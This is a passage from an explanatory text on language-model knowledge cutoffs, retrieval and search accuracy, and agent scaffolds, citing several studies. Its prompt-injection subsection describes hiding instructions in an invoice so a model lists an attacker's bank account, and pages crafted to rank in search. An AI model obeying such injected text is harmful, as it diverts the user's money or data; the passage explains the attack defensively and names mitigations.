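| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | September 2, 2026 (date of its model card) | 5 months, or 19 in those domains |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both dates for the Claude model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives its release date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the two cutoffs for the Gemini model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the document's date.

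A stated cutoff can mean more than one thing. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, separately from the date when the training data ends. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. A customer who compares one company's reliable date with the date another company's training data ends will get a misleading answer about which model has more recent knowledge.

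The gap at release also grows for as long as a fixed checkpoint stays in service. Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, when Haiku's reliable knowledge was 18 months old. An application that sends easy questions to Haiku, the cheaper model, answers them with knowledge 16 months older than Fable's, and the user may not notice the switch.

### Finding the date a model predicts best

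In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' stated cutoffs matched what the models had learned. The models they tested date from 2021 to early 2024, so the specific results are out of date, but the method and the causes of mismatch they found still apply.

The method relies on the fact that a model predicts text better if it has trained on that text or something close to it. The researchers took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version:

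perplexity = exp(average loss per token).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were picking at random from four options each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point was sometimes broad, and the researchers recommend treating a broad one as a range of dates.

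The researchers could check the results because the training data of these models was public or at least described. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens, searched for copies of the Wikipedia pages, and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. A document counted as a copy if no more than a fifth of it differed.

Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The compilers of that data had deliberately included the copy three times. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

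Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. The first is old text in new web crawls. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated batches. A batch from 2023 contains whatever was online in 2023, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other websites made years before. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Adding a recent crawl therefore adds some new facts but also repeats many old ones.

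The second cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers run software that deletes repeated passages, but it often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, and it can miss versions of an article from different years. The makers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site from one of their training sets. A model trained only on that set still had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from around January 2020, because other sites had republished the articles.

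One version of Pythia was trained on the data with three copies of Wikipedia, and another on the same data with duplicates removed. The second version lacked the sharp low point at March 2020, and its best-predicted date was earlier, closer to the dates of the older copies scattered through the web crawl. Removing duplicates usually improves training data, but here it removed the repetition that had tied the model to a recent date. Model size made little difference, as Pythia models from under half a billion to 12 billion weights all had their low point at the same date.

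A model can have learned about events after its best-predicted date. RedPajama could have learned about events in 2022 and still predicted the 2019 wording of most articles best. The method is most informative for pages where new facts replace old ones, such as a tax guide updated each year. A model trained on six copies of the old rate and one of the new rate may well give the old one.

### Testing recall of dated events

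A perplexity test needs the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions. They then manually selected 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have known beforehand, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

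Each model answered all the questions, about seven for every week, under instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where appropriate. The DeepSeek model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human markers.

If a model's knowledge stops at some date, its scores should drop there. To find the drop, the researchers put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT, which looks for the set of breaks that minimizes

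Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of breaks).

A segment's cost increases as its scores vary more around their average. Extra breaks always reduce the total cost, so the penalty β stops the algorithm from adding one for every small fluctuation. The algorithm does not need the number of breaks in advance, and a model can have none, one or several.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Boundaries found | "Don't know" rate after the last boundary |
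|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The developer's stated cutoff is close to one of the measured boundaries for both Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-OSS-120B's recall, however, dropped ten months before the cutoff OpenAI gives. Its training data may well run to July 2024 but contain too little about those ten months for the model to recall much.

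The models' own answers are the least reliable of the three and are usually too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training may make some models too cautious about what they know. Old text in the training data probably contributes too. September 2021 was the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and many web pages quote that chatbot giving the date. Several later models in the test gave the same month, including OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and, in one of its answers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model asked for its cutoff produces a probable continuation of the text, as it does for any other question, so it is more likely to give a date that appears often in its training data.

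Refusals can distort the estimates, because a model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date may know more than its answers show. The researchers therefore tracked refusals separately. Errors that overstated a model's knowledge were rarer. A model can guess which of two tennis players won a match, and the marking model might accept a reply that a boxer is still alive as of 2025 although he died that March. In one model they examined closely, only 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff got full marks, too few to obscure where its knowledge stopped.

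The test's questions all come from British and American news outlets, just over half of them from the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A boundary found this way is therefore weak evidence of when a model's knowledge of Polish politics or of a programming library ends. A model's size also affects how much it recalls inside its boundary. For events up to early 2023, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 averaged 1.44 points out of 2, and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.56.

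### Why some models show two boundaries

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers first pretrained such models on data that ended around the earlier boundary, then added a smaller amount of newer text. If so, a single stated cutoff does not show that the model has only partial knowledge of a long period.

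Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this explanation. The company says users can expect the model's knowledge to reach March 2026 in some domains, but warns that in others it may stop at January 2025, as it does for the Gemini 3 family. Google's *gemini-3-pro-preview* lists the January 2025 cutoff for an early member of that family, which Google last updated in November 2025. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to have inherited the older cutoff and gained later knowledge in some domains.

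The explanation is less convincing for the early boundary in LLMLagBench. At least eleven models from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, have their first break on February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same fortnight. A shared cause is more plausible, such as a change in the mix of questions or in the web text available to all of them. Harder questions alone cannot explain the break, because Grok-4 kept a high score until late 2024. So the final boundary for each model is better established than the reason for the first.

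### Errors that come from old knowledge

The most common error is an outdated fact given with full confidence. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge ends around the autumn of 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, and it gave no sign that its information might be old. The question contains no date and does not seem to be about current events, so a user has little reason to suspect that the answer is outdated.

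Models also invent answers to questions about events after their knowledge boundary. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of these questions and averaged 0.19 points out of 2, so most of its attempts were wrong. The small Gemma 3 4B declined 13% and averaged 0.14, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. All three had the same instruction to admit ignorance, so the differences come mainly from the models and their post-training.

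Models can be wrong about today's date because their fixed weights can't track it. If the bookkeeper asks whether an invoice due on June 30, 2026 is overdue and nothing in the context gives the date, the model has to guess the year from patterns in its training text. That text contains little from the final months before the cutoff and nothing from after it, so the guess tends to be too early. The model may then treat an overdue invoice as not due for another year.

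The same assumption can lead a model to dismiss real events as fiction. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described such a case in November 2025 after trying Gemini 3 before its release. The model kept answering that the year was 2024 and treated the news articles he showed it as fakes. It accepted the date only after he switched on its search tool. Adding true information to the context window does not always correct the error, because a model may treat a test or deception by the user as the more probable explanation.

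Anthropic has used a system prompt to keep a model from denying events that happened after its training cutoff. In a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published in August, Anthropic tells the model that the company suspended access to two other Claude models in June because of American export controls. It explains that these events came after the training cutoff and that the model knows of them only from this notice. It instructs the model to confirm them if a user asks.

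Software causes a similar problem, because old code stays online after the interface it was written for has changed. In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of its Python library that no longer supported the usual command for requesting a chat answer. Years of examples with the old command remained on the web, so a model could write code that looked correct but failed immediately. The same can happen with a model's own interface. Anthropic lists three changes in Claude Fable 5.1 that break programs written for Claude Fable 5. One is that forcing the model to use a tool now returns an error. A coding model that learned the old behaviour from text written before the release will tend to write requests that the new version rejects.

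### What a date in the system prompt can fix

Many products put the current date in the system prompt. This lets a model work out whether an invoice is overdue or how old someone is. It also gives the model a reason to expect that prices, laws and office-holders have changed. Estimating how much has changed also requires the model's cutoff date. LLMLagBench shows that models often get their own cutoff wrong by a year or more, so it is better for developers to state both dates.

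Putting both dates in the prompt does not supply the missing facts. Llama 3.1 might then have warned that its advice on lead could be out of date, but it still could not have given the European limit. LLMLagBench also suggests that a date does not reliably produce a warning. Many of its questions name the day of the event, and the prompt allows the model to say that it doesn't know, yet Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-120B answered most of the questions about events after their knowledge boundaries. Stating today's date in a system prompt might work somewhat better, because it is a stronger cue than a date in the question.

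The notice for Claude Opus 5, by contrast, contains the facts themselves. Its writers had to predict which events users would ask about, and a prompt has room for only a few of them. Developers can add newer knowledge by training the model again, or the model can use a search tool to find it when a user asks a question. Pęzik and colleagues caution that even a model with search may not recognise that a question depends on the date, as with the question about lead, and so may not search.

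## Adding knowledge through retrieval and search

Retrieval means finding relevant text in an outside collection and placing it in the model's context window. The collection can be the public web, a company's policy files or one person's email. Retrieval lets a model with fixed weights answer questions about events after its training cutoff, or about private documents that were not in its training data.

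### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has several hundred pages of billing rules, and the bookkeeper asks a chatbot, "What do we charge when a customer pays late?" A basic retrieval system prepares the rules in advance:

1. Software splits the documents into passages of up to a few hundred words. Neighbouring passages often overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next.
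2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector. This is a separate, smaller model whose training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. The software saves the vectors in an index, each linked to its passage.

The remaining steps happen when the question arrives:

4. The embedding model turns the question into a vector.
5. The index ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's.
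6. The scaffold puts the best few passages into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
7. The model writes the answer and names the passage behind each claim.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. All the vectors below have length 1, so the bottom line is 1. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

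| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Payment deadlines | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 + 0 + 0 | 0.80 |
| Office parking | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

A system that keeps the two highest-ranked passages would give the model the ones on late fees and payment deadlines. The system ranks passages even when none of them answers the question, so it may give the model two irrelevant passages and instruct it to answer from them.

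Comparing the question with every vector takes too long when there are millions of passages, so large systems use an approximate index. This index checks only a small part of the collection and occasionally misses the closest match.

### The 2020 method and current products

The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each. They then trained two models together: the question encoder, which turns a question into a vector, and the generator, which writes the answer. For a question x, the system retrieved the best few passages z and computed the probability of an answer y like this:

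p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's probability for a passage, which depends on its similarity score. The second is the generator's probability for the answer after reading that passage. Suppose the retriever gives two passages probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second. The total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If training moves the question's vector towards the first passage and changes the retriever's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the total rises to 0.74. The question encoder could therefore learn which passages were useful without anyone labelling them, although it started from a retriever already trained on labelled examples.

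Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder and the index fixed, because changing the encoder would have meant recomputing the vectors. The generator in their RAG system had only 400 million weights, but the system correctly answered 44.5% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval. They also showed that replacing the index could update the system's knowledge.

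Most products today attach search to a finished model instead. The developer connects a separately built search system and relies on the model's ability to use whatever is in its context. The developer can easily change the search system or the model without changing the other, and can use models whose weights they can't access. But the search system isn't trained to find the passages that help this particular model. The large AI companies do train their models to use search tools, but only in post-training, before release.

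### Keyword search, hybrid search and reranking

A vector captures the general meaning of a passage but can lose exact details. If the bookkeeper searches for invoice 20418, a passage about invoice 20481 may score almost as high. Keyword search matches the words themselves and gives rare ones more weight, so it finds the right invoice. However, it can miss a passage about "penalties on overdue accounts" when the question says "late fee".

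Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings. One common formula gives each passage the score

Σ 1 / (60 + rank),

with one term for each ranking. A passage that comes third in both gets 2/63, or 0.0317. A passage that comes first in one and tenth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, so it ends up slightly lower. The formula uses only ranks because the scores of the two kinds of search are not comparable.

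Many systems then rerank the results. The embedding model computes a passage's vector before the question is asked, so the vector can't be tailored to the question. A reranker takes the question and the passage together as input, so its attention layers can compare their words directly. It has to run separately for every question-passage pair, so systems typically use it only on the top 50 or 100 results. Reranking isn't always necessary. Lewis and colleagues' system didn't use it and still scored 44.5%, compared with 41.5% for an earlier system that did.

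### Searching over several rounds

The procedure above searches once, using the bookkeeper's own words. In current chatbots with web search, the model usually writes the queries, reads the results and then searches again or opens a page. The scaffold carries out each request and adds the result to the context. The model can therefore answer questions in which one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find out where a supplier's new owner has its headquarters, the model first has to find out who the owner is, then use the name in a second query.

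A web search usually returns a list of titles and addresses, each with a snippet of a few lines. To read a whole page, the model has to request it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened pages when using OpenAI's own search tool. The model searched on all 1,747 prompts, an average of 1.58 times each, but opened a page on only 46% of them. On the rest, it answered from snippets alone.

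### How much search improves answers

Walters and colleagues based their prompts on 225 facts that had changed after the model's training cutoff, such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or the warnings on a drug label. In one test, Luna was shown a statement containing either the current or the outdated fact and had to judge whether it was accurate. When it gave a judgment, it was right 55.7% of the time without search, little better than chance, and 97.5% of the time with search. When it had to supply the fact itself, search raised its accuracy from 23.3% to 93.5%.

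The gain is this large because the researchers chose facts that the weights could not contain. Search would help much less with questions about well-known facts, such as the capital of Australia.

Search brings a similar gain on news questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The four best chatbots got more than 90% right. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so even without search the models could work out many answers from the question and the options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, scores dropped by an average of 16–17%.

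Search also reduces the differences between models. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for testing AI products, gave four models 1,329 questions about current events. Without search, their scores ranged from 2.8% for GLM-5.2 to 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. With the same search service, all four scored between 79.2% and 84.8%. For questions like these, adding search mattered more than choosing a model with more knowledge in its weights.

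### Retrieval compared with a long context

If the firm's billing rules fit in the context window, the scaffold could skip retrieval and give the model all of them. This avoids the risk of retrieval missing the right passage but takes far more computation. If the rules come to 500,000 tokens, the illustrative model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 quadrillion operations to process them, not counting attention's comparisons between tokens. Processing 5,000 tokens of retrieved passages takes a hundredth of that. The provider can keep the key-value cache for the next question, but the cache for 500,000 tokens takes about 164 GB.

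Evidence is mixed on whether models answer better with retrieval or with the full document. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons. In one, a Llama 2 model with retrieval and a 4,000-token window matched a version that read the full document in a 16,000-token window. In another, GPT-4 did better on several tests when it received whole documents. In a third, retrieval beat the full document once the software put the retrieved passages back in their original order. These comparisons used models that are now several generations old.

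More recently, *LongR* (2026) compared systems that used retrieval with a model trained specifically to find and use evidence in long inputs. The trained model scored higher overall on a long-document test than the retrieval systems, including one that could search repeatedly. The paper suggests that passages similar to the question can leave out the context needed to connect them. Some of the competing models answered without reasoning first, which may have widened the gap.

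The choice depends mostly on where the evidence is. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that a long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly across many documents, and that retrieval works better when the evidence is in a few places. Answering the bookkeeper's question about late fees takes one passage. Answering whether any of the firm's rules contradict each other takes all the rules, and no single passage would resemble that question. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which software tries retrieval first and gives the model the full text only when a question needs it.

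Very large collections require retrieval. The Wikipedia passages in the 2020 experiment, for example, contained about 2 billion words, far more than any current context window can hold.

### Missing the right passage

In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English sources gave different details.

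Models also made errors when the question itself contained a mistake. The researchers changed small details in some questions to introduce a false premise, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on these. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time and invented an answer to fit it.

A search can find the right page without the model reading it. Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six setups of open models the same search results. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The difference could arise because models chose to read further on different kinds of question, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt for 50 questions about athletes who had changed clubs. When Gemma 4 31B, an open Google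 model, had to search, it accepted the old club 14 times, each time without opening a page. With the page in the prompt, it made no such mistakes. This is strong evidence that failing to read the page caused those errors.

Splitting documents into passages can also cause retrieval to miss relevant text. For example, one passage may state a late fee and the next may exempt charities from it. If the system retrieves only the first, the model will probably tell a charity that it owes the fee and cite a real rule as support.

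### Wrong and outdated sources

Old web pages stay online alongside new ones. Walters and colleagues checked the search snippets for 47 of the athletes and found the current club for 72% of these athletes and the former club for 70%, so a model that read only snippets often received both answers.

A reliable publisher can also have an outdated page. In one prompt, dated August 8, 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, opened no pages, and answered yes, citing an old article there. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Including Chriss's name in the query probably made the error more likely, since it favours pages from Chriss's time in the job.

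Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes similar errors in everyday information. Staff at this British fact-checking charity asked several chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

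Some sources are deliberately false. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported that chatbots were repeating material from an outlet under EU sanctions. But chatbots may still be safer than ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested both with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

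### Conflicts between old and new information

A model can have a page with the updated answer in its context and still give the old one. Thousands of training documents may have made the old answer probable, while a single retrieved page supports the new one. Both the training and the page affect the scores for the next token, and sometimes the old answer still scores higher.

Walters and colleagues examined this competition inside three open models. They gave each model a prompt that stated a player's former club as a known fact, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page, and asked which club the player was at. They then used the model's intermediate vectors to estimate which club it favoured at each layer. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. In these failures, the page raised the new club's score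 but lowered the old club's much less than when the model answered correctly. When Gemma answered wrongly, the old club led from the start.

The experiment shows that a page can affect the model's computation without changing its answer. It doesn't show how much of the old club's advantage came from the weights, because the club was in the prompt as well as in the training data.

This problem seems to be worse in small models. With the right page in the prompt, Qwen3 8B still accepted the former club in 8 of 49 cases. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 1 of 50, and Gemma never did. The commercial chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested rarely failed once they had a correct source. Repeating the question after each opened page can help, since the question otherwise comes before everything the model retrieves. In a harder test, where models had to find one outdated line among several true ones, repeating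 the question corrected 41 of 157 failures.

A model trained always to follow the retrieved page would follow false pages that its stored knowledge could have helped it recognise. Stored knowledge can also supply answers that retrieval misses. In the 2020 experiment, the system got 11.8% of answers right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A model therefore has to judge whether the page or its stored knowledge is more likely to be correct, and the dates of the page and of its training data are useful evidence.

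### Citations that do not support the claim

A model writes a citation the way it writes the rest of its answer, by predicting tokens, so the citation isn't a record of which text produced the claim. The model can answer from its weights and then cite a page that looks relevant.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, measured how often this goes wrong in the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split these into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages that Google cited, and classed 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention about 7% of all claims, contradicted just under 3%, and disagreed with each other on just over 1%. One summary, for example, stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft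 would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts. A claim judged unsupported can still be true. Some of the claims judged unsupported may also have had support that the test missed, because the researchers left out social media pages and could read only the visible part of paywalled pages.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited websites had little to do with whether the claims matched what the websites said. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper reported the claim in the summary.

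Checking the link can still catch many errors. When Walters and colleagues asked for answers with sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted those answers, compared with 6 of the 694 citations attached to current answers. The first group is small, but a reader who opened those links would usually have found the correct answer.

### Error rates in answers about the news

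*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international tests of AI answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added commentary. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

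The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. In one case, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a satirical radio segment as if it were news, and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

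The assistants had the most trouble with fast-changing stories. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it may have affected the sourcing results.

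These products have changed since 2025. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in May 2026 with 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Every model had web search available. An AI judge divided each answer into claims and checked them.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% |
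| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% |

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers, because each answer contains many claims (17 on average for Claude). Claude also scored highest for source quality, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that good sources do not guarantee accurate claims.

The exact rates are uncertain. Human experts often disagreed about whether a claim was false, such as whether "most states" was accurate. The AI judge also rejected some claims that the experts accepted, although a senior fact-checker later found many of these rejections reasonable. The judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that scored best, so it may have missed some errors typical of that model. Still, the difference between 9% and 43% is large enough to suggest that the models' accuracy really differed.

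### Prompt injection

A model receives retrieved text in the same input as its instructions. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved passage into one sequence. Current systems also give the model a single sequence of tokens, with markers where the user's message or a search result begins. Anyone who can put text where the system will retrieve it can therefore try to give the model instructions, which is called prompt injection.

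An attacker without access to the chatbot could send the bookkeeper's firm an invoice with an instruction in tiny white letters for AI systems to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. When the bookkeeper asks the chatbot weeks later to list this month's payments, retrieval finds the invoice, and the model may include the attacker's account in the list. On the public web, an attacker can write a page that closely matches a common question so that search systems rank it highly.

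Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-designed database stores whatever a customer types in the name field without running it as a command. A transformer has no such separation, because the same weights process every token and attention can carry information from any earlier token to a later one. Post-training can teach a model to treat search results as information rather than instructions, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that gets around it.

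An injected instruction can do more damage than a false claim because it can change the task. A chatbot that only writes text may mislead its user. One that can also send emails might forward private documents, and one that saves notes might carry the instruction into later conversations.

Developers can filter retrieved text for suspicious instructions, but a filter can miss instructions worded in new ways. Limits in the surrounding software are more dependable. If the payment system accepts only account numbers that an employee has already approved, it will reject an attacker's number even when the model includes it in a payment request.

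## How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A language model only produces tokens. Other software has to read those tokens and carry out any action they specify, such as changing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. In an agent, the scaffold does this in a loop. It carries out the action, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, until the task is done or the loop reaches a limit.

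### The agent loop

Most agents run some version of this loop:

```
context = system prompt + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat:
    reply = call_model(context)
    add reply to context

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop

    if the rules permit the call:
        result = run_tool(call)
    else:
        result = "Permission refused"

    add result to context

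    if the agent has hit its step, time or cost limit:
        stop
```

Only `call_model` uses the model's weights. The rest is ordinary code that a programmer can read and test.

A tool call is structured output from the model that asks the scaffold to do something. The scaffold puts a description of each tool in the context, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. In post-training, developers teach the model to write a call in a fixed format when a tool would help. A call that edits a program might look like this:

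```
{"tool": "edit_file",
 "path": "billing/fees.py",
 "old": "paid_on >= due_date",
 "new": "paid_on > due_date"}
```

The model writes these tokens like any others, and they change nothing until the scaffold acts on them. The scaffold checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, then applies its permission rules, which may require a person's approval. If the call is faulty, the scaffold adds an error message to the context, and the model can correct the call on the next pass.

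The pattern goes back to ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names it as an early agent framework. ReAct used examples in the prompt to make a model alternate between writing short pieces of reasoning and taking actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page. It added each result to the prompt, where it could affect the next piece of reasoning.

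### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has its own billing program, which wrongly charges a late fee to customers who pay on the due date. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The scaffold assembles the first context and then calls the model six times.

| Call | What the model writes | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to search the code for "late fee" | Runs the search and adds the one match, in `fees.py` |
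| 2 | A request to open `fees.py` | Reads the file and adds its 40 lines |
| 3 | A request to change `>=` to `>` in the date comparison | Checks that the agent may edit this folder, changes the file and adds a confirmation |
| 4 | A request to run the tests with `pytest` | Runs the command and adds the error "command not found" |
| 5 | A request to run them with `python -m pytest` | Runs the command and adds "24 passed" |
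| 6 | A summary of the fix, with no tool call | Ends the loop and shows the summary |

The model supplied the search term, the correction and the second test command, and the scaffold searched, edited and ran the tests. All six calls used the same weights. On the fifth call, the model could avoid the failed command because the scaffold had put the error message in its context. Without that message, the model might well have requested `pytest` again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold puts back.

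The 24 passing tests may not show that the fix works. If none of them covers a payment on the due date, they would have passed before the fix too. It is better to write a test for that case, confirm that it fails, and then change the code. A developer can put this procedure in the system prompt, or program the scaffold to reject a final answer until a new test has failed and then passed.

### Instructions, tools and the sandbox

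An agent's system prompt describes its job and sets standing rules, such as leaving the live customer database alone. The model usually follows these rules, but a long task or a prompt injection can weaken their effect, so the scaffold's permission checks should also enforce the most important ones.

Tool descriptions add input tokens to every call. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the standard set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, while a tool for running commands adds 325 with Claude Opus 5. Over 50 calls, the browser tool descriptions add up to about 330,000 input tokens.

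A long list of tools also gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which Vercel, a web hosting company, raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. This is one company's experience with one agent. Still, a tool that runs commands can often replace several specialised ones, since an agent can use it to search, edit and test.

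The sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent's commands run. It limits which files and networks those commands can reach. If the coding agent deletes the wrong folder, it damages only a copy of the project, and the developer can start again from the original. Mistakes can still affect the outside world through any tool that acts beyond the sandbox, such as one that sends email.

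### Keeping the record outside the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's service for running long tasks, which put the scaffold, the record of the work and the sandbox in a single container, an isolated package for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to find the cause of a stuck session, because a fault in the scaffold looked the same from outside as a lost network message. Opening the container to investigate could expose the customer's data.

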